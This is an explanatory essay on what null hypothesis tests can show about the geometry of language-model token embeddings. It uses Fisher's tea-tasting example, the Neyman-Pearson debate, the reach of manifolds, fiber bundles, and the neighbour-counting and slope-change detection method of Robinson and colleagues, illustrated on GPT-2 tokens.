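# What null hypothesis tests can and cannot show about the structure of neural networks

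## Null hypothesis tests and the vectors inside a language model

A null hypothesis test measures how surprising a set of data would be if some stated claim, the null hypothesis, were true. Statisticians developed such tests for field trials and biological measurements, and researchers now also run them on the inside of neural networks, the systems of learned numbers behind modern language models. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) treated the lists of numbers that four language models use to represent pieces of text as points in space, and tested whether the points around any given one lie on a relatively flat and smooth surface. They call a failure to reject the null hypothesis "uninformative", but say that rejecting it at a particular piece of text implies an irregularity in the space nearby. Whether they are right depends on what such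 a test can show in general, and on what it can mean to test numbers that a computer file already holds in full.

### Tokens and embeddings

Before a language model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens. A token may be a whole word, a fragment such as "aunder", or a single symbol such as "#". Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 tokens and stores an embedding for each one, which consists of 768 numbers learned during training. The embeddings form the columns of the embedding matrix, which contains about 38.6 million numbers in GPT-2. When a token appears in a prompt, the model looks up the token's column and passes it to later layers.

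A list of 768 numbers gives the position of a point in a space of 768 dimensions, just as two numbers give a position on a map. Distance works as it does on a map too. For embeddings x and y,

d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₇₆₈ − y₇₆₈)²].

Robinson and colleagues computed this distance for every pair of tokens, about 1.26 billion pairs in GPT-2. The analysis took roughly twelve hours per model on a desktop processor, and nearly all of that time went into computing the distances. The test uses only these distances, not what a token means or how people use it.

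### The parts of a test

The standard introduction to null hypothesis tests is a tea-tasting experiment. *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956), a reprint of a chapter from 1935, describes a lady who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. In one version of the experiment, a coin toss decides the order for each of eight cups, and the lady tastes each one and says which went in first.

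The null hypothesis is that her answers are unrelated to the order of pouring, so each has a probability of one half of being right. The alternative is what the tester thinks might be true instead, in this case that she is right more than half the time. The test also needs a statistic, a single number that summarises the data, and here we can use the number of correct answers. Under the null hypothesis, the 2⁸ = 256 patterns of right and wrong answers are equally likely, so we can find the probability of any number of correct answers by counting the patterns that have that number.

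| Cups right | Patterns out of 256 | p-value | Outcome at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1/256 ≈ 0.004 | reject |
| 7 | 8 | 9/256 ≈ 0.035 | reject |
| 6 | 28 | 37/256 ≈ 0.145 | fail to reject |
| 5 | 56 | 93/256 ≈ 0.363 | fail to reject |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. For seven cups right, it is the probability of getting seven or eight right, which is 9/256. Fisher explains that the better score must be included because a rare result is not evidence of skill if chance would often produce a better one. The tester rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below the significance level, α, which the tester should fix beforehand.

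A test can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm, or error of the first kind, occurs when the test rejects a true null hypothesis. With the rule "reject at seven or more", a taster who only guesses causes a false alarm 3.5% of the time, which is within the 5% limit set by α. A miss, or error of the second kind, occurs when the test fails to reject a false null hypothesis. The miss rate can be computed only for a specified level of ability. If the taster is right three times in four on average, she scores seven or eight with probability 0.37, which is the power of the test against that alternative, and the test misses her ability the other 63% of the time.

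Robinson and colleagues set α at 0.001 for each token. At that level, the tea experiment could never reject the null hypothesis, because even a perfect score has a p-value of about 0.004. The power would be zero even for a taster who never made a mistake. A strict threshold makes false alarms rare, but it leads to misses unless the data are plentiful.

Fisher argued that a null hypothesis has to be exact, because the tester must be able to derive from it how often each result would occur. In his tea-tasting experiment, the hypothesis that the woman can tell the difference is not exact, because it doesn't specify how often she would be right. In the token test, we can calculate how many other tokens should lie within each distance of a token if the space around it is flat and smooth. We can't do this if we assume only that the space is irregular, because there are countless ways to be irregular.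 Smoothness therefore has to be the null hypothesis, and Fisher wrote that a null hypothesis is "never proved or established, but is possibly disproved".

### What a p-value is not

If the lady gets seven cups right, p = 0.035, but this does not mean there is a 3.5% chance that she was guessing, because the calculation assumes that she was. The probability that she was guessing also depends on how common the ability is. Suppose 1,000 people take the test and ten of them can identify a cup correctly three times in four. About four of those ten will get seven or more cups right, and so will about 35 of the 990 guessers. Roughly nine in ten of the people who score that high are therefore guessing, although each has a p-value of 0.035 or less.

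A p-value also does not measure the size of an effect. A very small departure from the null hypothesis can produce a tiny p-value if there is enough data, and a test with little data can miss a large departure.

In the textbook chapter *Interpreting Non-Significant Results*, Lane warns against the opposite mistake of treating a high p-value as evidence for the null hypothesis. The test cannot distinguish an absent effect from a very small one. In the worked example in LibreTexts' *Non Significant Results*, another edition of the same chapter, the true success rate is 0.51, the null hypothesis puts it at 0.50, and the p-value is 0.62. An experimenter who took that result as proof of the null hypothesis would be wrong, but only by 0.01, and one can reasonably question how much such a small error matters. The founders of hypothesis testing disagreed about how to handle that question.

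### Two readings of a failure to reject

In 1935 Hugo Buchanan-Wollaston, a fisheries naturalist who had studied with Fisher, complained in *Nature* that British scientists were using one test both to refute a hypothesis and to confirm it. Inman (1994), in *Karl Pearson and R. A. Fisher on Statistical Tests*, reprints the exchange that followed. Buchanan-Wollaston gave the example of testing whether a sample comes from a population with the bell-shaped normal distribution. If the result falls just short of significance, an infinite number of other distributions would fit the sample as well or better. "Judgment must be reserved", he wrote. Fisher agreed, replying that tests of significance can reject hypotheses that the data contradict but can never establish a hypothesis as certainly true. He also thought that only people who misunderstood these tests committed errors of the second kind,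 since someone who never accepts a null hypothesis cannot accept a false one.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had by then proposed a different view. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) doubted that any test based on probability could by itself give valuable evidence about the truth of a particular hypothesis. They instead treated a test as a rule of behaviour, in which the investigator computes a number from the data, rejects the hypothesis if the number exceeds a limit, and otherwise accepts it. Accepting a hypothesis in this sense means acting in a certain way. Someone who follows the rule does not learn whether the hypothesis is true this time, but knows how often the rule will go wrong over many uses. They compared choosing the limit to the old problem of deciding how many votes a court should need to convict. Mathematics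 can show how to control the risks of convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, but the investigator must decide how to balance them. An employer who turns away every taster who gets six or fewer cups right is following such a rule, and can know that it will turn away 63% of those who are right three times in four.

Fisher's and Neyman's positions were closer than their quarrel suggests. Neyman and Pearson allowed for "remaining in doubt" in place of acceptance. Fisher would call a phenomenon demonstrable only when an experimenter knew how to run an experiment that rarely failed to give a significant result, which amounts to requiring high power. Fisher and Neyman disagreed about whether the rate of misses belongs in the theory of a test. Neyman (1956), in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, insisted that it does, and that one use of this rate is to decide whether a failure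 to reject counts as any sort of "confirmation".

Neyman had an example that was awkward for Fisher. In agricultural trials of two fertilisers, researchers would test whether the effect of one depended on the amount of the other. Fisher and a co-author had found no significant dependence between nitrogen and phosphate in one such analysis, and then presented their results as though there were none. In effect, they accepted a null hypothesis. Neyman had shown that with only three repetitions of each treatment, a number then in use, tests could miss real dependence often enough to make misleading conclusions far more common than the significance level would suggest.

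When Robinson and colleagues call a failure to reject uninformative, they are reserving judgement as Fisher advised. None of their tests rejects the null hypothesis for the token "#" in GPT-2, and they rightly decline to conclude that the space around "#" is smooth. On Neyman's view, however, the failure to reject is uninformative only because of what is now known about this test. If someone worked out how often the test would detect an irregularity of a stated kind and size, a failure to reject could be evidence against irregularities of that kind, but Robinson and colleagues give no such rate.

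### Sample and population when every number is known

We can't observe the taster's ability directly, so we use the cups to learn about it. In an embedding matrix, every number is available, so we can calculate which token lies nearest to "#" and how far away it is, and a p-value would add nothing to the answer. A test is useful only for structural claims, which go beyond the listed numbers to the shape or organisation behind them. One example is the claim that the embeddings come from a manifold, a space that looks like ordinary flat space of one fixed dimension near every point.

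The points alone cannot settle a claim of this sort, because a smooth curve can run through all 50,257 of them if it twists enough, and so can a surface full of creases. Robinson and colleagues point out that UMAP, a widely used program for fitting manifolds to data, will fit some smooth shape to any data set, even if the shape has to bend very sharply, and will not report that none is suitable. The null hypothesis can therefore be refuted only if it limits how sharply the space may bend, which it does through a quantity called reach. It also has to include an assumption about how the points were generated, because without one there are no probabilities and so no p-value.

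In most applications sampling provides that account. A pollster interviews a thousand voters out of millions, and the p-value refers to the other samples of a thousand that the pollster might have drawn. But GPT-2's vocabulary is not a sample from a known, longer list. Robinson and colleagues answer that the tokens "can be thought of as a sample from a probability distribution" on a continuous space of possible tokens, the token subspace. The distribution they choose spreads probability evenly by volume, so a region with twice the volume should receive about twice as many tokens. The number of tokens in a region can then be used to estimate its volume, and the p-value refers to other vocabularies that might have been drawn from the same space.

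This assumption differs in kind from the one behind the tea experiment, where coin tosses physically produce the probabilities. Fisher gives the example of an experimenter who puts sugar in all the cups with milk first and in none of the others, so that anyone could sort the cups without tasting the order of pouring. Random assignment protects the test against differences already present among the cups, including those nobody has noticed. GPT-2's tokens did not get their positions by random assignment. Training moved them there, adjusting them all within the same model, and it may well have packed them more densely in some regions than in others. Counts could then depart from the null hypothesis's prediction even if the space were smooth.

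Fisher would not have objected to a population merely because it was imaginary. Inman quotes him as saying that in scientific work the populations behind a significance test are "exclusively the product of the statistician's imagination". Karl Pearson, Egon's father and the inventor of a much-used test of fit, went further and stopped asking whether a hypothesis was true. For him a test measured how well a mathematical form described the observations, and he was willing to use it on data that had not been sampled at random. In the 1935 exchange he used his test to check a theory about the shapes of the orbits of 116 double stars. The p-value was below 0.0000005 for the full set and 0.79 for the 83 stars with the most nearly circular orbits. He called the theory a poor description of the full set and a reasonably good one of the 83, but refused to call it true or false in either case. He added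 that he had never found a normal curve to fit anything once there were enough observations.

Under Karl Pearson's interpretation of hypothesis tests, a rejection at a token would mean only that a smooth space with evenly spread tokens is a poor description of the distances around that token. This interpretation doesn't assume a population of unseen tokens. Saying that a rejection implies an irregularity in the token subspace is a stronger claim, because it requires the subspace to have a shape independent of the particular tokens in it.

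## What the flat-and-smooth hypothesis says

The null hypothesis of the token test is that the space around a token is a manifold, or a more general shape that Robinson and colleagues call a fiber bundle, and that its reach is not too small.

### Manifolds and their edges

A manifold is a space that looks flat near every point. Its dimension is the number of coordinates needed to give a position, and it is the same everywhere. A circle is a manifold of dimension one, since a short enough arc is almost a straight line. The surface of a globe has dimension two, and a flat street map works well for any small part of it.

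A singularity is a point where a space is not a smooth manifold. A figure eight has one at its crossing, where four arms meet instead of two. Robinson and colleagues call such a place a pinch point and compare it to the links in a chain of sausages. A drawing pin, idealised as a line joined to the middle of a disc, has a singularity at the joint because its dimension changes there. The line needs one coordinate and the disc needs two, and the space around the joint looks like neither. Another kind of singularity is a cusp, a sharp tip like the one at the origin on the curve y² = x³. We could bend that curve into a straight line, but anyone travelling along it would have to reverse direction at the tip, so it isn't smooth.

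A disc that includes its rim is a manifold with boundary, meaning that near every point it looks either like flat space or like flat space cut off along a straight edge. It is not quite a manifold, because a point on the rim has space on only one side. Three sheets of paper glued along a common edge, like pages at the spine of a book, do not form a manifold with boundary.

Robinson and colleagues see possible cusps and pinch points among the tokens of Mistral 7B, another of their four models, in a plot that reduces 4,096 dimensions to three. This is weak evidence, because reducing dimensions can create such features, just as a smooth loop of wire can cast a shadow that crosses itself or has a cusp.

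### Reach

The reach of a shape is the largest distance τ such that every point closer than τ to the shape has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 5 has a reach of 5, because its centre is equally far from every point on the circle, and every other point in the plane has just one nearest point. *Minimax Rates for Estimating the Dimension of a Manifold* (Kim, Rinaldo and Wasserman, 2016) equivalently describes the reach as the radius of the largest ball that can roll freely over the manifold.

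*Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* (Aamari, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proved that a manifold without boundary can have a small reach either because it bends tightly somewhere or because two parts of it pass close to each other. If a road doubles back so that two straight stretches run 10 metres apart, its reach is at most 5 metres, because a point midway between the stretches is equally close to both. The figure eight, the drawing pin and the cusp all have a reach of zero, because points arbitrarily close to each shape have two nearest points on it. A flat disc, like every convex shape, has infinite reach despite its rim.

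### Why smoothness alone cannot be tested

A smooth curve can run through all the tokens, so their positions could never contradict a null hypothesis that required only smoothness. We can draw one by joining the points in any order with straight lines, shifting the lines wherever they cross, and rounding off the corners so that the curve still passes through each point. In 768 dimensions there is always room to avoid crossings. The curve can take any smooth path between the points, so there are infinitely many such curves. *Density estimation on an unknown submanifold* (Berenfeld and Hoffmann, 2020) illustrates this with a gentle curve and a contorted one through the same points.

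More data would not solve the problem, because Berenfeld and Hoffmann proved that if the reach can be arbitrarily small, no method can reliably estimate how densely points are packed at a given place. Finding a smooth surface near the data does not settle the question either. Choi (2026), in *Manifold Hypothesis*, describes how to certify that a particular smooth surface lies within a stated distance of the set that noisy data came from, but warns that the set itself could still have branches.

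Setting a minimum reach makes it possible to refute the hypothesis. Suppose 100 dots are arranged in ten rows of ten, 1 cm apart, and the hypothesis is that they lie on one unbroken smooth curve inside a square with sides of 10 cm. A curve with a reach of 0.5 cm can pass through them all by running back and forth along the rows and turning in half circles of radius 0.5 cm. But if the reach must be at least 1 cm, a ribbon that extends 1 cm to either side of the curve cannot overlap itself, so its area in square centimetres is at least twice the curve's length in centimetres. The ribbon must fit inside a square with sides of 12 cm, which has an area of 144 cm², so the curve can be at most 72 cm long. A curve through all the dots must be at least 99 cm long, because it makes 99 steps of at least 1 cm each. We can therefore reject the hypothesis with certainty.

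Kim and colleagues use a similar argument to choose between two possible dimensions. They find the shortest route through all the points, and choose dimension one if the route is short enough for a curve with the assumed reach. For higher dimensions, they raise the length of each step to a power before adding the results. But their limit on a manifold's volume depends on the dimension of the surrounding space. For a curve in 768 dimensions with a reach of one half, the limit is proportional to 2⁷⁶⁷, a 231-digit number, so it rules out nothing in practice. A useful test in such a large space therefore needs a separate limit on volume. It also needs a limit on dimension, because the whole 768-dimensional space is itself a flat manifold that contains every token.

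### A test with unknown constants

Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, impose all three limits. They consider manifolds without boundary that lie inside a ball of radius 1 and have dimension d, volume at most V and reach at least τ. Their algorithm takes independent random points from an unknown distribution and measures how well a manifold fits by the mean squared distance from the distribution to the manifold. It then reports one of two conclusions:

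- Some manifold with volume at most CV and reach at least τ/C has a mean squared distance of at most Cε.
- No manifold with volume at most V/C and reach at least Cτ has a mean squared distance of at most ε/C.

The conclusion is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The number C depends only on d and provides some slack, so in borderline cases both conclusions are true and the algorithm may report either.

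The limits on reach and volume restrict how complicated a manifold can be. If a manifold has reach τ, the part of it within a small distance r of any of its points has a volume of at least some fixed multiple of rᵈ. A manifold of volume V can therefore contain only a limited number of such parts without overlap, so a limited number of points can describe it to any required precision. Fefferman and colleagues use this to prove that, with enough data, the average squared distance from the sample to a manifold is close to the true average for all the possible manifolds at once.

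Robinson and colleagues object that the paper does not include the values of key constants, which makes the test impossible to use. The objection is fair. If C were 1,000, a manifold could pass with a reach 1,000 times smaller than the one requested. But knowing the constants would not be enough. The number of points required is of the order of

n = [N ln⁴(N/ε) + ln(1/δ)] / ε², where N = V[1/τᵈ + 1/(ετ)^(d/2)],

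and the number of arithmetic operations is exp(C(V/τᵈ) n ln(1/τ)). Suppose we want to allow for a sphere of radius one half, so that d = 2, V = π and τ = 0.5. With ε = 0.1 and every unknown constant set to 1, n is about 14.5 million, while GPT-2 has only 50,257 tokens. The number of operations has about 55 million digits. These are worst-case guarantees and a practical method might need far less, but nobody could run this algorithm as it stands.

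The algorithm also tests something different from the token test, because it averages over the whole vocabulary. Squared distances inside a ball of radius 1 can't exceed 4, so 100 stray tokens out of 50,257 would add less than 0.01 to the average. A vocabulary could therefore pass even if the space were badly irregular around a few of its tokens.

Later work has not produced a test that would suit an embedding matrix. In *Testing the variety hypothesis*, Lerario, Roos Hoefgeest and colleagues (2025) replace the limits on volume and reach with a limit on the degree of the polynomial equations that define the shape, so they can include shapes with singularities. They prove that a suitable algorithm exists but do not construct one. In *Testing Algebraic Complete Intersections*, Tamai (2026) constructs one for a narrower class of smooth shapes. The bound on the sample size it needs grows as the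 dimension of the surrounding space raised to the power of the degree plus one. For degree two and 768 dimensions, that is a factor of about 453 million. Missing constants are also still a problem. Choi relies in part on a later theorem by Fefferman and others, and reports having no usable value for its constant.

### Fiber bundles and Theorem 1

Robinson and colleagues count how many tokens lie within each distance of a given token, rather than searching for a surface that fits the tokens. They allow the space to have a higher dimension at small distances than at larger ones, as earlier studies of token embeddings had led them to expect. In *The structure of the token space for large language models*, Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024) estimated dimensions in three models and concluded that each token subspace consists of pieces with different dimensions. In *Probing the topology of the space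 of tokens with structured prompts*, Robinson, Dey and Kushner (2025) found that the token space of Llemma 7B, another of the four models, has a base with roughly five to ten dimensions and small-scale variation with many more.

A fiber bundle, as Robinson and colleagues use the term, consists of a space T, a base space S, which usually has a lower dimension, and a smooth map p from T onto S. At every point of T, the matrix of first derivatives of p must have rank equal to the dimension of S, so small movements in T can produce movement in any direction in S. The points of T that p sends to the same point of S form a fiber. If T is a long ribbon, for example, and S is its length, then p maps each point to its position along the ribbon, and each fiber is a short line from one edge to the other. T may have a boundary, as the ribbon does. Mathematicians usually call this structure a fibered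 manifold. Robinson and colleagues suggest thinking of the base as signal and the fibers as noise, in which case the noise has the same dimension everywhere.

Their Theorem 1 concerns the volume v(r) of the part of T within distance r of a token. If the tokens are spread evenly by volume, v(r) is proportional to the number of tokens we should expect there. The theorem assumes that T is compact, which means roughly that it is finite in extent and includes its edges, and that it sits smoothly in the embedding space with reach τ. For each token there is then a distance ρ, no greater than τ, such that for small r

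v(r) = O(r^(dim T)) if r ≤ ρ,

v(r) = v(ρ) + O((r − ρ)^(dim S)) if r ≥ ρ.

Robinson and colleagues take this to mean that the number of tokens within distance r grows as a power of r. The exponent is the dimension of T up to ρ and the dimension of S beyond it, so it may fall as r grows but cannot rise. A volume-growth curve plots the number of tokens against r on logarithmic axes, where a power of r appears as a straight line whose slope is the exponent. Robinson and colleagues therefore expect the curve to consist of straight segments with decreasing slopes.

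### The strip

Robinson and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a long flat strip, for which we can calculate the curve exactly. Let the strip have half-width a and put a token on its midline. A disc of radius r around the token lies entirely inside the strip until r reaches a, so the area within distance r is πr². Beyond that, the edges cut off the top and bottom of the disc and the area is

2[a√(r² − a²) + r² arcsin(a/r)].

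The slope of the curve is then

2r² arcsin(a/r) / [a√(r² − a²) + r² arcsin(a/r)].

| Distance r | Area within r | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5a | 0.79a² | 2 |
| a | 3.14a² | 2 |
| 1.25a | 4.40a² | 1.32 |
| 2a | 7.65a² | 1.09 |
| 4a | 15.83a² | 1.02 |
| 10a | 39.93a² | 1.003 |

The strip is a surface up close but almost a line from far away, where its area inside the disc is close to 4ar, that of a rectangle with length 2r and width 2a. Most of the change in the curve's slope happens soon after the disc crosses the strip's edges, which produces a visible corner.

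The strip shows the difference between the two null hypotheses. A manifold without boundary has no edges, so its slope should stay the same at distances well below its reach. Robinson and colleagues reject the manifold hypothesis if the slope changes significantly in either direction, but they reject the fiber bundle hypothesis only if the slope increases significantly. With enough tokens, they would reject the manifold hypothesis but not the fiber bundle hypothesis for the curve from the strip's midline. The rejection would be due to the strip's edges rather than any bending, because the strip is convex and has infinite reach.

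For a token on the line of the drawing pin, the slope is 1 until r is large enough to include part of the disc, and then it rises. With enough tokens, this rise would lead us to reject both hypotheses.

### Whether the theorem gives exact slopes

The notation O(r²) means only that a quantity is at most some constant times r² when r is small. A volume that grew as r³ would also satisfy this bound. The proof of Theorem 1 gives only upper bounds, so the theorem alone does not determine the slope or prevent it from rising.

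At small distances other results fill the gap. Kim and colleagues quote a lower bound for manifolds without boundary, which is that the volume within distance r is at least

ωrᵈ(1 − (r/2τ)²)^(d/2),

where ω is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. Between this and the upper bound, the only possible power at small distances is d.

In high dimensions, though, the slope stays nearly constant only at very small distances. A 50-dimensional sphere is smooth, has no edges, and has a reach equal to its radius. Its slope starts at 50 but falls to about 47 at half the reach and about 35 at the reach itself. A significant change in slope below the assumed reach could therefore come from curvature that the manifold hypothesis allows. The slope can also rise on a smooth manifold. On a long cylinder, it increases from 2 to about 2.07 as r grows from zero to the cylinder's radius, which is also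 its reach.

Beyond ρ, the formula in Theorem 1 can be wrong. A wide flat slab of half-thickness a, whose base has dimension two, is a counterexample. For a token on the middle plane, ρ = a, and the volume within distance r exceeds v(a) by 2πa(r² − a²). Just beyond a, this excess is roughly proportional to r − a, which is too large to be O((r − a)²). The proof first derives a simpler bound, a constant times r^(dim S), and Robinson and colleagues introduce the error when they recentre that bound on ρ. The simpler bound holds for the slab, and the slope falls from 3 towards 2 as they expect.

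The expected pattern can fail even in the strip. For a token at a distance of 0.1a from one edge, the slope drops from 2 to about 1.64 soon after the disc crosses that edge. It then rises to about 1.94, because the part of the disc inside the strip gets closer to a half-disc, whose area also grows as r². The slope falls towards 1 only after the disc crosses the far edge. The rise is small and might be hard to detect in data, but it happens in a shape that is a fiber bundle by definition. A significant rise is therefore evidence against straight segments with decreasing slopes, a narrower claim than the fiber bundle hypothesis.

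Robinson and colleagues also set no limit on the dimension of T, so T could be a large ball in the full 768-dimensional space. Such a ball is flat and has infinite reach. In that case, the token positions can contradict the null hypothesis only under the assumption that the tokens are evenly spread.

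## How the test is carried out at one token

To test a single token, Robinson and colleagues count its neighbours at increasing distances and look for a point where the count starts to grow at a clearly different rate.

### Counting the neighbours

The first step is to compute the distance between every pair of tokens. Robinson and colleagues store all the distances in one table, which for GPT-2 has 50,257 rows and 50,257 columns. At eight bytes per number, the table takes up about 20 gigabytes, and their desktop computer had 32 gigabytes of memory. After that, the remaining steps take a few minutes for the whole vocabulary.

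Each column of the table holds the distances from one token to all the others. Sorting the column puts the token's neighbours in order, so if the hundredth neighbour is at distance 3.8, there are 100 tokens within 3.8. In their 2024 paper on the structure of the token space, Robinson and colleagues describe this as a Monte Carlo estimate of volume, which means an estimate from random points. If each token stands for a volume M, then k tokens stand for a volume Mk. Nobody knows M for a real model, but it does no harm, because

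ln(Mk) = ln M + ln k.

Changing M moves the whole volume-growth curve up or down on logarithmic axes without affecting its slope.

The curves cover a narrow range of distances. Robinson and colleagues' conference poster plots three GPT-2 tokens for counts between 10 and 1,000, and the distances run only from about 3.6 to 4.0. This is normal in a space of many dimensions. In 50 dimensions, a ball with a 10% larger radius has 117 times the volume, so nearly all the neighbours inside any ball drawn around a token are close to the ball's edge.

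### Estimating the slope

The next step is to estimate the slope at each point along the curve by a three-point centred difference. This takes three successive points and calculates the slope of the straight line from the first to the third. The result serves as the slope at the middle one. If N(r) is the number of tokens within distance r, the slope at rᵢ is

[ln N(rᵢ₊₁) − ln N(rᵢ₋₁)] / [ln rᵢ₊₁ − ln rᵢ₋₁].

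The table below applies the formula to two invented curves. The first and last rows have no slope because they lack a neighbour on one side.

| Distance r | Straight curve: tokens within r | Slope | Steepening curve: tokens within r | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | 10 | – |
| 2 | 40 | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | 160 | 2 | 40 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 640 | 2 | 160 | 2 |
| 16 | 2,560 | 2 | 640 | 2 |
| 32 | 10,240 | – | 2,560 | – |

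On the straight curve, the count quadruples whenever the distance doubles, as it would on a flat surface, so the slope is 2. On the steepening curve, the count at first only doubles when the distance doubles, as it would along a line, but from distance 4 onwards it quadruples. A token on the line of the drawing pin would have a curve roughly like this. At distance 4, where the true slope jumps from 1 to 2, the formula gives (ln 160 − ln 20)/(ln 8 − ln 2) = 1.5, because a centred difference uses points on both sides of the corner.

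Real counts are not this tidy. Suppose the tokens really are scattered independently and evenly over a flat space, and we estimate the slope from the distances of the a-th and b-th nearest neighbours. The standard error, as a fraction of the slope, is then approximately

√(1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a).

Between the 10th and 20th neighbours this comes to 32%, and between the 100th and 200th to 10%. If the true slope is 50, an estimate of 34 or 66 would not be unusual at the start of the curve. Robinson and colleagues leave out counts below ten in the 2024 paper for this reason. The error also depends on the spacing of the three points. If they were three consecutive neighbours, the difference in ln r between the first and third would have a standard deviation of 71% of its average anywhere on the curve.

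Fitting one line to many points gives a steadier estimate. The 2024 paper did this by least squares, choosing the line that minimises the sum of squared errors over a band of neighbours. But a line fitted across a corner averages the two slopes and hides the corner. The method also requires choosing the band, and Robinson and colleagues found that the right choice "depends delicately" on the particular curve.

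This choice affected the estimates when Curry, Lagasse and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game*, applied the same counting method to a different kind of model, a small neural network that had learned to collect coins while avoiding spotlights. Their "tokens" were about 4,500 images from 250 runs of the game. When they fitted slopes over a fixed range of distances, the estimated dimensions ran from 6 to 45, and some images had too few neighbours for any estimate. When they used the 50th to 90th neighbours instead, almost no image had an estimated dimension above 21. They chose the second band because the curves looked straightest there when plotted. That is reasonable for describing the data, but it makes the band a poor one for finding corners, because choosing the straightest part of the curves tends to exclude them.

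The slope is also not always a dimension. In an early version of the token paper, Robinson and colleagues reported a dimension of more than a million for Llemma 7B at small distances. Its embeddings have only 4,096 coordinates, so no shape in that space can have more than 4,096 dimensions. With a slope of a million, the count doubles when the distance grows by 0.00007%, so the reported figure probably reflects many tokens at almost exactly the same distance from the one at the centre.

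### Deciding which changes of slope count

Because every estimate is noisy, the slope changes a little at every step along any real curve. Robinson and colleagues use a constant false alarm rate detector to pick out changes too large to be noise. Engineers developed these detectors to find aircraft in radar readings, which record the strength of the echo from each distance. A fixed threshold works badly because rain or waves can raise the background in one direction and not in another. The detector therefore estimates the background from the readings on either side of the one being tested, usually skipping the closest few in case the aircraft's echo has spilled into them, and sets the threshold at some multiple of that estimate. The threshold rises and falls with the background, which keeps the rate of false alarms the same everywhere.

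On a volume-growth curve, the detector looks for changes of slope instead of echoes. A simple version might compare each change with 16 others nearby. If all of them were independent noise from a normal distribution centred on zero, a change would exceed 4.0 times the typical size of the other 16 (their root mean square) only once in a thousand times. That multiple would be 3.3 if we knew the noise level exactly, but 16 readings give only a rough estimate of it, so the multiple has to be higher.

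Suppose the slope jumps by 12 at some distance. If the typical size of the nearby changes is 2, the jump is six times as large and its p-value is about 0.00002, so the detector flags it. If their typical size is 5, the same jump has a p-value of about 0.03 and the detector does not flag it. Two tokens with equally sharp corners can therefore get different results because one has a noisier curve.

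The false alarm rate stays constant only if the surrounding readings are a fair sample of the noise, and there are a few reasons to doubt that here:

- The noise is not the same all along the curve. If the points are evenly spaced in distance, slopes near the start depend on fewer tokens and vary more.
- Neighbouring slope estimates share data. In the toy table, the count at distance 8 goes into the slopes at both 4 and 16, so their errors are related.
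- A second corner among the surrounding readings makes the background look noisier than it is, which can hide the first. Radar engineers have the same trouble with two aircraft flying close together.

Robinson and colleagues do not explain in the preprint how they turn the detector's output into a p-value, so it is unclear whether the level of 0.001 applies to each position along the curve or to the curve as a whole. If a detector checks 100 independent positions with a false alarm rate of 0.001 at each, the probability of at least one false alarm on a perfectly straight curve is 9.5%, compared with 0.1% if the level applies to the whole curve.

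Robinson and colleagues check part of the method on artificial data. They scatter random points over a long flat strip and find that the counts closely follow the curve that geometry predicts, including its corner. This supports using counts in place of volumes, at least in two dimensions. This check does not measure the false alarm rate, which would require drawing many random samples from a smooth shape whose curve has no corners and seeing how often the detector reports a corner.

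### From a change of slope to a rejection

Robinson and colleagues describe three tests that use the same curve. One tests the manifold hypothesis, and the other two test the fiber bundle hypothesis, one at small radii and one at larger radii. All three consider only distances below an assumed reach. The table shows what each change of slope leads them to reject.

| Significant change of slope | Manifold hypothesis | Fiber bundle hypothesis |
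|---|---|---|
| None | fail to reject | fail to reject |
| Decrease | reject | fail to reject |
| Increase at a small radius | reject | reject at small radius |
| Increase at a larger radius | reject | reject at larger radius |

The lists of results from Robinson and colleagues give a clue to how the p-values work. They contain 23 rejections of the fiber bundle hypothesis across the four models, and the manifold hypothesis is also rejected at each of those tokens. In 22 of the 23 cases, the p-value for the fiber bundle hypothesis is the one for the manifold hypothesis rounded up to one significant digit. For "aunder" in GPT-2, for example, 0.000132 becomes 0.0002. The exception is "HO" in Mistral 7B, where 0.000567 becomes 0.0005.

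This pattern suggests that the procedure calculates one p-value for each change of slope and uses its direction only to decide which hypotheses to reject. A separate test for increases alone would normally give a p-value about half as large, because it would not count decreases of the same size as equally extreme. If that is how the procedure works, it wrongly rejects the fiber bundle hypothesis at only about half the stated rate, since about half of the false alarms at any position would be decreases.

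The early version of the paper labelled these rejections "base" and "fiber". Later versions label them "larger radius" and "smaller radius", with the same tokens and p-values. The newer labels are better because the detector finds a corner at a certain distance along a curve. A rejection means that the fiber bundle model does not fit around the token, so it makes little sense to assign the misfit to the model's base or its fibers.

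### Three tokens in GPT-2

Robinson and colleagues illustrate the procedure with "#", "¢" and "$". They note that "#" and "$", unlike "¢", play an important part in many programming languages.

The method finds no corner in the curve for "#", and the curve's slope is about 53. With that slope, the 1,000th neighbour is only about 9% farther away than the 10th. If the space around "#" is flat and the tokens are evenly spread, an estimate from those two neighbours alone would have a standard error of about 4, so the dimension could easily be 50 or 56.

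For "¢", the slope changes at a distance of roughly 3.9. Robinson and colleagues count this against the manifold hypothesis but not the fiber bundle hypothesis, so the slope must decrease there. For "$", the slope changes twice. The change near 3.8 contradicts only the manifold hypothesis, so it must also be a decrease, while the change near 4.0 contradicts the fiber bundle hypothesis and must be an increase. The number of tokens around "$" therefore grows quickly, then more slowly, then quickly again as the distance increases.

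| Token | Change of slope | Hypotheses the pattern would contradict | Result at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| # | none | neither | fail to reject |
| ¢ | decrease near 3.9 | manifold | fail to reject |
| $ | decrease near 3.8, increase near 4.0 | manifold and fiber bundle | fail to reject |

The last column differs from the plot, which labels the corners for "¢" and "$" as rejections. Robinson and colleagues explain that these tokens are missing from their lists of results because the p-values are larger than 0.001. The plot shows what a rejection would look like, but none of the three tokens produces a rejection at the level they use everywhere else.

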